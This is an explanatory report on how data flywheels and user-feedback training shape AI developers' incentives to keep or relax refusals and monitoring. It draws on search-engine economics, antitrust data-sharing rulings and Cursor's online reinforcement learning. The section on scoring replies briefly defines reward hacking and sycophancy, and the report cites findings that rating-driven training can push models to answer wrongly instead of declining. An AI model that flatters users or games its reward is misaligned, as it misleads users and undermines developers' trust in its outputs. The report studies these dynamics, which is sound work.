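# How training on user data affects AI developers' incentives to relax safety behavior

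## How usage data can raise or lower the cost of a safety restriction

Companies that run chatbots and other AI products collect *deployment data*, which are records of how people use the products: prompts, replies, ratings, edits that users keep or undo, and return visits. A company can study or train on this data to improve the product. If the better product attracts more use, the company collects more data, and the cycle repeats. Investors and product managers call this a *data flywheel*.

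The same companies restrict what their products do. *Safety behavior* means refusals, monitoring of use, and restrictions on who may use a model or for what. A refusal can be a polite sentence or an error code. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that answered some requests with an error code and the message "Content Exists Risk".

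Safety restrictions turn some users away, and a developer that trains on user data also loses the data those users would have generated, which could have improved its product. A developer that notices this loss may relax its restrictions. But users also leave products that harm or embarrass them, and the developer loses their data too, so training on user data could instead give it more reason to keep the restrictions.

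Refusals can fall without a developer relaxing its safety behavior. Some are *false refusals*, which the developer's own rules did not call for, such as declining to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". Usage data can help a developer find these errors, and correcting them need not make the model less safe. Refusals can also fall because the developer has cut its *safety margin*, the caution it keeps beyond what it expects to need. Nothing may go wrong for a long time, but the developer has less protection if its expectations were mistaken.

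### Learning across users and learning about one user

Kartik Hosanagar of the Wharton School defines the flywheel narrowly, as a product designed so that users' actions continuously generate signals that improve the AI in near real time (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026). An archive of old records, such as the financial data Bloomberg used to train BloombergGPT, does not qualify. BloombergGPT beat the general-purpose GPT-3 on finance tasks at launch, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overtook it within a year. In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) similarly distinguishes having data from controlling its flow and from feedback loops, and argues that market power increasingly lies in shaping what data will exist in future. A safety restriction does not affect the data a company already has, but it can reduce the flow of new data.

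Usage data can improve the product for everyone or only for the person who supplied it. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, calls these across-user and within-user learning. A search engine learns across users when one person's clicks improve the next person's results. A *data network effect* is the benefit one user gets when other users' data improves the product. Within-user learning happens when an assistant learns one customer's habits and documents. Its main commercial effect is to make leaving harder, because a rival would have to start from nothing. Hagiu's example is a company's customized version of ChatGPT, which improves as staff use it but adds none of what it learns to the general model.

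A safety restriction that drives some users away can cost a developer less when the product learns within users than when it learns across them. With across-user learning, where each person's data improves the product for everyone, each departure makes the product slightly worse for those who stay, which may prompt more departures. With within-user learning, the developer loses only what it knew about the person who left, and long-standing users have a reason to put up with an occasional refusal because the product has adapted to them.

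Economists who study these loops are cautious about their strength. Hagiu counts Google search and Spotify among the rare products with naturally strong loops, because ordinary use reveals what people want and the learning is automatic. Chatbot companies had to build their loops by adding thumbs-up buttons or asking users to choose between two replies. They must also pay to clean, secure and process the data, and a rival can often buy data or find a substitute. *Data-enabled learning* argues that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects (the kind that make a telephone more useful as more people own one) and less likely to lock customers in. In Hagiu and Wright's (2023) formal model, published as *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, a firm's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve, how much data it already has and what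 customers believe. The best measurements of how fast the returns to data diminish come from web search.

### From user reactions to a trained model

A chatbot begins as a model that learns to predict text from a very large body of documents, a stage called pretraining. Later training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI described how it does this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The company first trains the model on example replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

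OpenAI gets its scores from various sources. A common one in the industry is a *reward model*, a second model that developers train to predict which reply people prefer. Developers can also use automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. Hosanagar considers loops built on such checks the most powerful because they need no human reaction. When a developer relies on these checks, users' irritation at refusals affects training less, though it may still affect sales.

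A *user signal* is a user action that the developer treats as a judgment of a reply, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted edit or a continued chat. Developers can train a reward model on user signals or use the signals directly as scores. They can also run an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares their behavior. The result can decide which version the company releases, so a company may respond to users' dislike of refusals without training on their chats.

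A reply can score well without being good. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and it is an obvious danger when those same users score the replies.

### Volume: lost users and lost records

If a restriction drives users away, the developer loses the data they would have supplied. It is hard to measure how many people leave because of a refusal, since users who get refused differ from those who do not. But chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer in two public collections of real chatbot conversations.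 In seven of the 13 estimates precise enough to use, a refusal cut the chance of another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points, while the other six showed no clear effect.

For one model, Koala-13b, the raw gap between refused and answered users was 21 points. When Kireyev compared similar cases, the gap shrank to 3 points and was not statistically significant. The raw gap was larger because people who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the model replies. A company that looked only at the raw gap would greatly overestimate how many users stop because of its refusals.

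The effect of a refusal also varied with the users. A refusal by GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with a higher share of risky prompts. With GPT-3.5-turbo, most users who replied to a refusal retried or escalated the same request. These retries are also deployment data, which a team building misuse detectors could well want.

These results show that refusals can end conversations, but they don't show what share of customers a developer loses or how much data it loses for good. Kireyev measured whether someone sent one more message in the same conversation, which is weak evidence of whether that person came back the following week. The models are also old, among them the GPT-4 of March 2023, and many of the users were enthusiasts and testers.

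Some users who leave over a restriction go to competitors. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimates how users choose between models, using data from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' replies to their own prompt. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. The paper estimates that requiring the same moderation of every model could raise the proprietary models' market share. The cost of a restriction therefore depends partly on whether rivals have it too.

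There is also evidence that moderation can please users. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023) compared moderated and unmoderated chatbots on the chat platform Chai. Users often had some preference for the system trained to encourage safe content. This is an early result from one platform, but it shows that a restriction does not always reduce the amount of data users provide.

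### Signal: what users reward

A safety restriction can weaken even if no users leave because of it. If users give refusals low ratings and the developer trains on those ratings, the training will tend to remove refusals, whether or not anyone at the company decided to relax a rule.

Users tend to rate refusals lower than ordinary replies. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed almost 50,000 votes between pairs of replies on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time, with ties among the other outcomes. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, and only 4% when the competing reply was an ordinary answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16%. The penalty for refusing was smaller when the prompt was clearly sensitive or when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

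People may prefer a wrong answer to none. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 replies. Some replies were correct, some were deliberately false, and most participants also saw some refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct replies, then with false ones, and least with refusals, although they recognized the false replies as less accurate. Yet their ratings of the system as a whole did not differ between versions that refused and a version that never did. A developer that trains on reactions to single replies would therefore conclude that refusals are a defect, even though asking people about the whole product would not show this. Nahar and colleagues warn that optimizing for immediate satisfaction may push models to answer wrongly instead of refusing. The refusals in the study were about missing knowledge, not dangerous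 requests, so the result applies to safety only by analogy.

Developers can respond to bad ratings without making the model answer everything. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 user study by Mingqian Zheng and colleagues, tested several styles of refusal and found that flat refusals drew the worst reactions and partial answers the least negative ones. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explaining refusals raised satisfaction when 2 of 18 replies were refusals but made no significant difference when 4 were. A developer can also add a separate safety score and give it enough weight to keep users' votes from eroding refusals.

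### Storage: the same records serve training and monitoring

A company can train on conversations only if it keeps them, and it needs many of the same records to investigate misuse. Longer *retention*, the length of time a company stores user data, gives the training team more material and lets investigators connect requests that look harmless one at a time. Wanting more training data can therefore lead a company to monitor misuse better, though its users lose some privacy. Competition may not prevent that loss. Stucke's *AI, Antitrust and Privacy* argues that more competition can make matters worse where firms profit from surveillance.

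Stored conversations also let a company estimate how much refusals reduce continued chats, though much of the harm that refusals prevent does not appear in the logs. An A/B test of refusals would require the company to answer risky prompts on purpose, which is ethically awkward. Kireyev's method needs only existing logs and costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, or roughly $9 for a sample of 30,000, plus some computing. Kireyev notes that someone could misuse the method to raise engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests. Strict models are the hardest to audit this way. Llama-2-13b-chat, for example, refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few answered ones for a precise comparison.

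### How the loop multiplies a loss

A small calculation illustrates how much the flywheel could add to the cost of a restriction. The example is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that each user a developer loses today costs it *f* more users in the next period, because it has less data and the product is slightly worse. Those users cost it *f*² in the period after, and so on. Let *d* be the discount factor, the weight the developer gives to a loss one period later. The total loss for each user who leaves today is then

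1 + *df* + (*df*)² + … = 1/(1 − *df*),

provided that *df* is less than 1. Take a restriction that drives off 10,000 users, with *d* = 0.9. If *f* is 0.05, the total comes to about 10,470. If *f* is 0.2, it comes to 12,195. A weak loop adds less than 5% to the cost of caution and a fairly strong one adds 22%.

The same multiplier applies to users who leave because of a safety failure. Suppose that without the restriction there is a 5% chance of a scandal that drives away 300,000 people, an expected loss of 15,000. With *f* = 0.2, that loss grows to about 18,290, compared with 12,195 caused by the restriction. The restriction was already worth keeping before the developer considered data, and the loop adds to its value. The loop strengthens whichever incentive was already larger, without changing which one that is.

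The flywheel can still change a close decision. Suppose a restriction drives off 10,000 users and prevents an expected loss of 8,000, and the developer values the restriction's other benefits, such as avoiding fines and harm to outsiders, as much as 2,200 users. Without a flywheel, the net loss is 2,000 users, so the developer keeps the restriction. With *f* = 0.2, the net loss grows to about 2,440, and the developer drops it. The flywheel multiplies the loss of users but not the harm to people who aren't users, so a stronger flywheel gives that harm relatively less weight.

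Real users differ in how useful their data is. The people who leave because of a refusal may supply little useful data, while a scandal may drive away ordinary customers whose data is more useful. A company in a hurry will also heavily discount scandals because they are uncertain and in the future.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes the incentive to prevent failures when one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Accidents such as toxic replies or unqualified advice cost those firms money, but this cost falls as the companies collect more data for safety training. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, while the supplier may spend too little because it does not receive the full benefit of its spending. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main analysis assumes that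 the supplier bears no direct cost from accidents. A chatbot company that serves the public under its own name is more exposed to such costs.

### When a small lead becomes a monopoly

The multiplier above stays modest because *df* is well below 1. If losses fed on themselves more strongly, a small setback could cost a developer the market. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model that possibility. Their law of motion for a firm's stock of useful data, *D*, is

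d*D*/d*t* = *ηQ* − *μD*.

*Q* is the amount of use, *η* is the rate at which the firm turns use into training material, and *μ* is the rate at which that material goes stale. If use is steady, the stock of training material settles at *ηQ*/*μ*. A restriction that permanently cuts use by 5% will therefore eventually cut the stock by 5%, and *μ* determines how quickly.

Zhang and Zhang assume that customers move readily to the more capable model, and that more data is worth little without more computing power, and vice versa. They also assume that a model's economic value rises more than proportionally with these inputs, and that a model trailing the leader loses value faster. From these assumptions they derive a threshold for the ratio *η*/*μ*, below which an early lead fades and several firms coexist, and above which the lead grows until one firm has the whole market. In their simulation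 of four firms, one of which starts with 10% more data, the threshold is about 1.5. Their baseline ratio is 1.2, so several firms coexist.

These two numbers deserve little trust. Zhang and Zhang chose the baseline to lie below the threshold and give no separate value for the rate at which data goes stale. Their formula has a problem as well. It states that the market tips toward one firm when

(*ηQ*/*μD*) × *θ*(1 − 1/*N*) × *γ*(1 − *α*) > *δ*₂,

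where *θ* is customers' sensitivity to capability, *N* the number of firms, *γ* the returns to scale, *α* the share of computing power in production and *δ*₂ the penalty for trailing the leader. But in a steady state *ηQ* equals *μD*, so the first term is 1 and the ratio *η*/*μ* no longer affects the outcome. With the published values the left side is then about 1.58 and the right side 0.6, which would make even the supposedly stable baseline unstable. The penalty for trailing is also a stabilizing force in the formula, whereas in the simulations the market stays balanced when Zhang and Zhang remove it.

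These faults do not undermine the general idea that a temporary loss of users can become permanent if a loop is strong enough. The model does not include safety behavior, however, so it cannot be used to predict whether fear of such a loss would make a developer relax a restriction or guard more carefully against a scandal.

### Four questions for each case

A company that collects data and later relaxes a rule has not necessarily relaxed it for the data. Four questions help to tell.

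1. Did usage data improve the product? If the company never used the records, or gained little from them, the flywheel was too weak to explain much.
2. Did safety behavior change? Fewer false refusals are an improvement under the company's existing rules. A narrower rule, weaker monitoring or wider access is a change in safety behavior.
3. Was data the reason, or revenue and engagement? A customer who leaves stops paying and stops spending time with the product, as well as supplying records. The motives are easiest to separate where they diverge, for example with free users who cost more to serve than they bring in but whose conversations are useful for training.
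4. What pushed back? Laws, large customers, staff and bad publicity can all make a relaxation expensive, and so can the departure of users after a failure.

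## Web search: what extra user data is worth, and whether chatbots are alike

Studies of web search are relevant mainly to the first of the four questions, whether usage data improved the product. They did not examine safety restrictions, but their estimates show roughly how much a search engine's quality would fall if a restriction drove away some of its users.

### How clicks improve search results

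A search engine keeps an index of web pages and a log of past searches. For each query, the log records how often people clicked each result. If most people who typed a query skipped the first two results and clicked the third, the engine can move that page to the top for the next person.

The engine can also learn from similar queries. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) examines Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich. When someone typed "Lady Gaga best hits", Cliqz also drew on clicks from searches for "Lady Gaga hits", according to the study's supplementary materials.

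A search engine soon learns which page people want for a popular query, and further clicks mostly confirm it. It may have one click or none for a rare query, so the next few clicks can change the ranking a lot. Rare queries also make up a large share of searches. In one week of April 2020, the most popular 0.2% of queries in Cliqz's data had about 72 searches each and made up 11% of the traffic, while the least popular 95% had about one search each and made up 74%. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found that over 12 months, more than 38.7% of searches on Bing, Microsoft's much larger search engine, were for queries that people had typed fewer than 100 times.

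### The feedback loop in the case against Google

The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google was a monopolist that had behaved anticompetitively. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android phones. The government argued that such practices kept searches away from rivals, which needed those searches to improve. Its complaint described search algorithms as "constantly learning which organic results and ads best respond to user queries" (quoted in Manne and Auer, *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, 2024). On this view, Google's defaults bring it more searches, which improve its results and ads, and rivals fall further behind.

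Google replied that people choose it for its quality, that they can easily switch, and that extra data brings only modest improvements.

Each search that a default brings in gives Google both a log record and a chance to sell an ad, so the $26 billion does not measure what Google would pay for the data alone.

### How much more data improves results

Cliqz agreed to rerun 5,000 queries with the same algorithm but 12 different amounts of click data, from all the data it had down to 0.1% of it. Klein and colleagues then had people score the results for 493 of the queries, at five of the 12 data levels, on a seven-point scale. The raters did not know which search engine had produced each list.

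For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data, but for rare queries it was still rising at 100%. The overlap between Cliqz's top five results and Google's, which the researchers measured at all 12 levels, followed the same pattern. With 1% of its data, Cliqz found nothing for 51% of the rated queries, compared with 3% with all its data. Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's for popular queries but much worse for rare ones. The company announced its closure within days of the experiment.

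Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, because an engine with less data would also have a less well-trained algorithm. But the estimates may overstate the late improvement for rare queries, because of how Cliqz removed data. It multiplied each click count by the fraction of data it was keeping and rounded down, so a page with a single recorded click lost it at the first cut, to 90%. Random removal would usually have kept that click.

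Bing's logs allow an estimate for a larger company. Allcott and colleagues took 43,991 queries that Bing had not seen in the previous year and followed them for another year. They measured how often people clicked the top result as the searches accumulated. The kind of person who types a query can change over time, so they counted only the improvement that came from changes in the top result. They fitted the curve

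*r* = *α* + *β*(*n*^(1−*θ*) − 1)/(1 − *θ*),

where *r* is the click-through rate (the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result), *n* is the number of earlier searches for the query, *α* is the starting rate, *β* is the value of additional data and *θ* sets how quickly the returns diminish. Their estimate of *θ* is about 0.95. At exactly 1 the curve becomes logarithmic, which means that every doubling of the data adds the same amount. Going from 1 search to 5,000 adds 6.1 percentage points by their estimate, or about half a point per doubling. Access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

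This curve helps reconcile the two studies. A tiny company like Cliqz would have to double its data many times to match Google, and each doubling would help, while Bing is only a few doublings away.

The curve also gives a rough estimate of the effect of losing users. If a restriction permanently reduced a search engine's searches by 10%, spread evenly over all queries, its click-through rate would eventually fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. The drop would be about the same for large and small engines. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative because they studied only new queries and had to extrapolate to popular ones.

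In a third study, *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) worked with a Chinese technology company to measure what happened when its app lost a leading search engine's suggestions. The app suggested ways to complete a search as the user typed. Some suggestions came from the company's own data and some from the search engine. For 108 days, the company randomly assigned more than 2.3 million users to a version with or without the search engine's suggestions.

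Removing the leader's suggestions cut clicks on suggestions by 4.6% on average. The drop was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but about 4% in the last few, apparently because the company was collecting more data of its own. A short experiment would therefore have made the leader's data look about twice as valuable as it proved to be. By the study's estimates, a 4.6% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by less than 1%.

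The company lost finished suggestions, which reflect the leader's algorithm as well as its data, so the data alone could be worth less. The study also found that relying on the leader slowed the company in building up its own data.

### Why better results win few users

Better results help a company only if people notice them and switch. To find out whether they do, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States, 96% of whom searched mostly on Google. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The researchers offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks. For some of those who accepted, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results.

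People who got the reversed results rated Bing's quality lower. But Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

People also cannot respond to an improvement they never see. When the researchers asked Google users which search engine they wanted, 1.2% switched to Bing. Of the users who took the $10 and tried Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it after the payments ended. Most who kept it said it was better than they had expected. The researchers also estimate that 34% of users do not think about the choice and stay with whatever engine they have.

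For these reasons, a gain in quality can leave market shares almost unchanged. In a simulation of US desktop search, Google had 88.9% of the market and Bing the rest, and giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's share at 88.9%. Even when the simulated users paid attention and judged both engines correctly, the extra data shifted less than half a percentage point of market share. Making Bing the default in every browser shifted 39 points, but it left many users with an engine they liked less, a loss estimated at $73 per user per year.

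When a policy in the simulation moved users from one engine to the other, the flywheel increased the shift by only about 1% through the resulting change in data quality. That corresponds to an *f* of about 0.01 in the multiplier described earlier, far below the invented values of 0.05 and 0.2.

These estimates cover desktop users from an online survey panel, who were richer and better educated than the average American. The researchers reran the simulation with the strongest response to quality that their data allowed, and the effect of data sharing stayed small. Three of the five researchers have worked at Microsoft Research, which could bias them toward Bing, and another has consulted for Google.

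Users notice a refusal much more easily than a slightly worse ranking, so they might leave a chatbot over refusals more readily than they leave a search engine over less relevant results. The search evidence suggests that most of the developer's loss would then come from losing those users, and that the later drop in quality from having less data would add little.

### Orders to share search data

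Regulators in Europe and a court in the United States have ordered Google to share search data with competitors. The European rule comes from the Digital Markets Act, which sets obligations for the largest technology platforms. Google began selling a dataset under this law in March 2024, but a privacy filter removed most of the rare queries. A query could be included only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This excluded more than 90% of unique queries, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). The records were also four and a half months old on average when buyers received them. The data that rivals could buy therefore mostly covered queries they could already answer well, and included very little on the ones where they needed help.

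On July 16, 2026, the European Commission set out how Google must share its search data. Search engines can get daily records for up to five years, at a price that reflects Google's costs. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page confirms that AI chatbots with search functions are also eligible, though Google had tried to exclude them. Google must start sharing by January 2027, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). Google's Kent Walker objected that the company would have to expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar firms without adequate anonymization.

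Companies that license the data must pass external audits. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, has complained that nobody outside Google checks its figures on costs and filters (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

US Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 order requires Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how users interact with results. AI companies can qualify if they compete in search or plan to. The case is on appeal. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but to stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, which Mehta had allowed (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides then asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In a dispute over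 how to carry out the order, Google has told the trial court that the government wants measures that go beyond it (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

Experts disagree about whether sharing search data will do much for competition. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) argue that it should reduce the barriers rivals face because of their small scale. The simulation by Allcott and colleagues points to a negligible effect on market shares, but it modeled only Bing, which already has a lot of data. Smaller engines and new AI search products may gain more. Klein and colleagues call sharing necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient.

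### What sharing does to the value of one user's data

Several companies can use the same record without using it up. As Klein and colleagues point out, Google therefore keeps all its data under a sharing rule and loses only its exclusive access.

Mandatory data sharing changes what a company loses when a user moves to a competitor. Without it, the company loses the user's future data and the competitor gains it. If both companies must share, both can use that data to improve their products. The first company still loses revenue, but it no longer falls behind on data. Such a rule would weaken any data-related reason to relax a safety restriction but leave the commercial reasons in place.

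Under the European rule, a small search engine that loses a user to Google can still license the anonymized records of that person's searches, but Google gets no such access when it loses a user to the small engine. The rule also makes Google's records less of a competitive advantage, since its rivals can use them too.

Sharing user data could also increase the pressure to relax safety restrictions. If it makes competing products nearly as good as the leader's, people who dislike a refusal will have better alternatives. The pressure would then come from the risk of losing revenue rather than from the value of the data.

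### Whether chatbots work the same way

The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2023 that large technology companies could use their stores of training data, among other resources, to dominate AI. Manne and Auer, writing for the International Center for Law and Economics, consider such fears overblown, as do Abbott and Marar (2026) in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Both papers argue that AI developers can buy data or collect it from the web, and that good engineering matters more than having the most data.

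Abbott and Marar's main example is ChatGPT. Google and Meta had far more user data than OpenAI, yet in April 2023 ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors, compared with 19.5 million for Google's chatbot, Bard. They also note that 17 laboratories had produced models that outperformed GPT-4 by November 2024, so OpenAI's technical lead did not last either.

Google's slow start shows that search data did not decide the contest, but it doesn't show that chatbot data is worth little. Google's data came mostly from search and Meta's from social networks, and neither company had much data on how people react to a modern chatbot. Manne and Auer themselves argue that data from the market a company wants to enter is more useful than data from a neighboring one. OpenAI began to collect that kind of data once ChatGPT became popular.

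The skeptics are also answering a different question, which is whether data keeps competitors out of the market. A developer can value its users' data, and hesitate to lose it, even if competitors can enter easily.

Market shares since then do not settle the dispute. *When does quality beat data?* (Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's successor to Bard, lost about 5% of their market share in 2025 while smaller rivals such as Claude and Perplexity gained. Abbott and Marar's figures show Gemini rising from 13.4% in September 2025 to 14.6% in December, and ChatGPT at 61.3% in December, close to the 60% that Manne and Auer estimated almost two years earlier. A strong data flywheel could explain why ChatGPT stayed so far ahead, but so could habit and a famous name. The smaller rivals' gains show that a lead in data is not decisive, but they do not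 show how much the data helped.

Halaburda and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when a better newcomer can overtake an incumbent that has more data. Both products are free, and users can switch at no cost. The incumbent's share grows if users' benefit from data is above

(*v* − 1)/*D*₀ + *θ*(1 − *γ*),

and the newcomer's share grows if it is below. Here *v* − 1 is the newcomer's lead in basic quality and *D*₀ is the incumbent's initial stock of data. *θ*, which has a different meaning from the one in the Bing study, measures how strongly users prefer one product's style to the other's. *γ* is the fraction of the data's value that survives from one period to the next.

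In one of the paper's illustrations, *v* is 1.1, *D*₀ is 0.5, *θ* is 1 and *γ* is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.7. If only a quarter of the data's value survived each period, the threshold would rise to 0.95, and the newcomer could win even when users benefited considerably more from data. The model also supports the point about sharing, because if both companies must continuously share their data, both survive, and the one with the better basic product keeps the larger market share.

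How fast chatbot data goes stale therefore matters. A click on a web page stays informative as long as the page remains a good answer. But AI developers replace their models often, so a thumbs-down on a reply from last year's model may concern a mistake the current model no longer makes. Prompts stay useful longer than ratings do, because they show what people want help with.

It is less clear whether chatbots have an equivalent of the rare query. Prompts are long and varied, so almost all of them would count as rare queries in a search engine, which might make each additional record valuable. But a language model can apply what it learned from one prompt to many others, so it may need few examples of each kind. A developer could test this by repeating the Cliqz experiment, training copies of one model on different fractions of its user data and comparing the results.

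Chatbot developers also have more substitutes for user data than search engines do. They can train on *synthetic data*, which models generate, although Abbott and Marar acknowledge that training on AI-generated text can make models worse. They can pay experts to write tasks, or use public collections such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A competitor can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it some of the benefit of the leader's data without the leader's users. These substitutes work best for skills with answers that a developer can check, and are less useful for learning which tone people like or what they will want next month.

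Some contracts prevent developers from training on usage data. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not train on their business customers' data by default. If a refusal drives away one of these customers, the developer may lose a large account but almost no training data. A developer that relaxes a restriction to keep such a customer is therefore protecting its revenue. The data flywheel can explain relaxed restrictions only for consumer products and for businesses that have agreed to share their data.

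## Cursor: retraining a coding model on user reactions every few hours

Cursor, which makes a program for writing software with AI, has updated two of its models, Tab and Composer, several times a day using users' reactions to them. Most AI companies train on fixed collections of data and release a new model every few months. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. By the end of November, the product had been renamed Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Tab and Composer both predate the new name.

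### How Tab learned when to show nothing

Tab is an autocomplete model. Whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, it predicts what the user will do next, and the user can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe the model's training in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (RL is reinforcement learning). They report that it handles over 400 million requests a day.

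Unwanted suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes even a perfect model could not predict what the user is about to do. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, handled this with a separate filter. The filter scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to avoid making unwanted suggestions.

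In a simplified version of Cursor's rule, Tab earns a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. Below 25%, showing nothing yields a higher reward, so this trains Tab to withhold the suggestion. Cursor's actual rule also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

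The 25% threshold was Cursor's choice. Rewards of 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one would move it to 50%. With no penalty for rejection, Tab would earn the most reward by making a suggestion whenever there was any chance the user would accept it. The same user reactions can train a model to hold back or to pester people, depending on how the company scores them.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the suggestions it dropped were ones they would have rejected.

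A chatbot developer could use a similar rule to teach a model to admit ignorance, by penalizing wrong answers and giving zero reward for declining to answer. Cursor sets the reward for making no suggestion and doesn't ask users to rate that choice, so it avoids the low ratings that refusals got in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

The rule would not teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who asks for help with a crime is likely to accept a good answer, so *p* is high and the model gets more reward by answering. The developer would still need a separate safety score for these requests.

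### Why the data must come from the current version

Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient* method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model's choices are partly random. The standard formula for the update is

∇*J* = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*)].

*J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model does, *R* is the reward, and *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model does *a* in state *s*. The symbol ∇ means the direction to adjust the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to increase a quantity fastest. E is an average over what the current model does.

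After an update, the model behaves differently, so the old records no longer give the right average. If a new version starts suggesting variable renames, for example, the old records contain no reactions to those suggestions, and Cursor has to release the new version to find out whether users want them. When Jackson and colleagues wrote their post, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next step.

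A record loses most of its value for this kind of training within hours. A competitor that bought Cursor's archive could not use it to run the same training loop, and if users left Cursor, its model updates would get worse almost immediately.

Old records are still useful for other kinds of training. In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, released Grok 4.5, which they had trained together. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model's training data included trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) of Cursor data showing how developers and AI agents work with code. The model could learn from these records even though they came from people using other models.

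### The same loop for a coding agent

Composer takes on larger jobs than Tab. It is an agent that reads and edits files, runs commands and works through a task in many steps. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding sessions, but as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In March 2026 they described a second stage of training that uses real people:

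1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond.
3. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
4. It calculates how to change the model's weights and makes the change.
5. It tests the new version for lost quality, partly on CursorBench, its own set of coding tasks.
6. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

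The whole cycle takes about five hours. Even with data from the current version, the rewards are noisy, so Cursor needs a large batch for each update.

Cursor keeps most details of its rewards secret. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, research lead Federico Cassano would say only that the live loop looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with a result. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two signals Cursor uses to evaluate changes to the software around the model. One is the share of the agent's code still in the user's project after set periods. For the other, a language model checks the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report.

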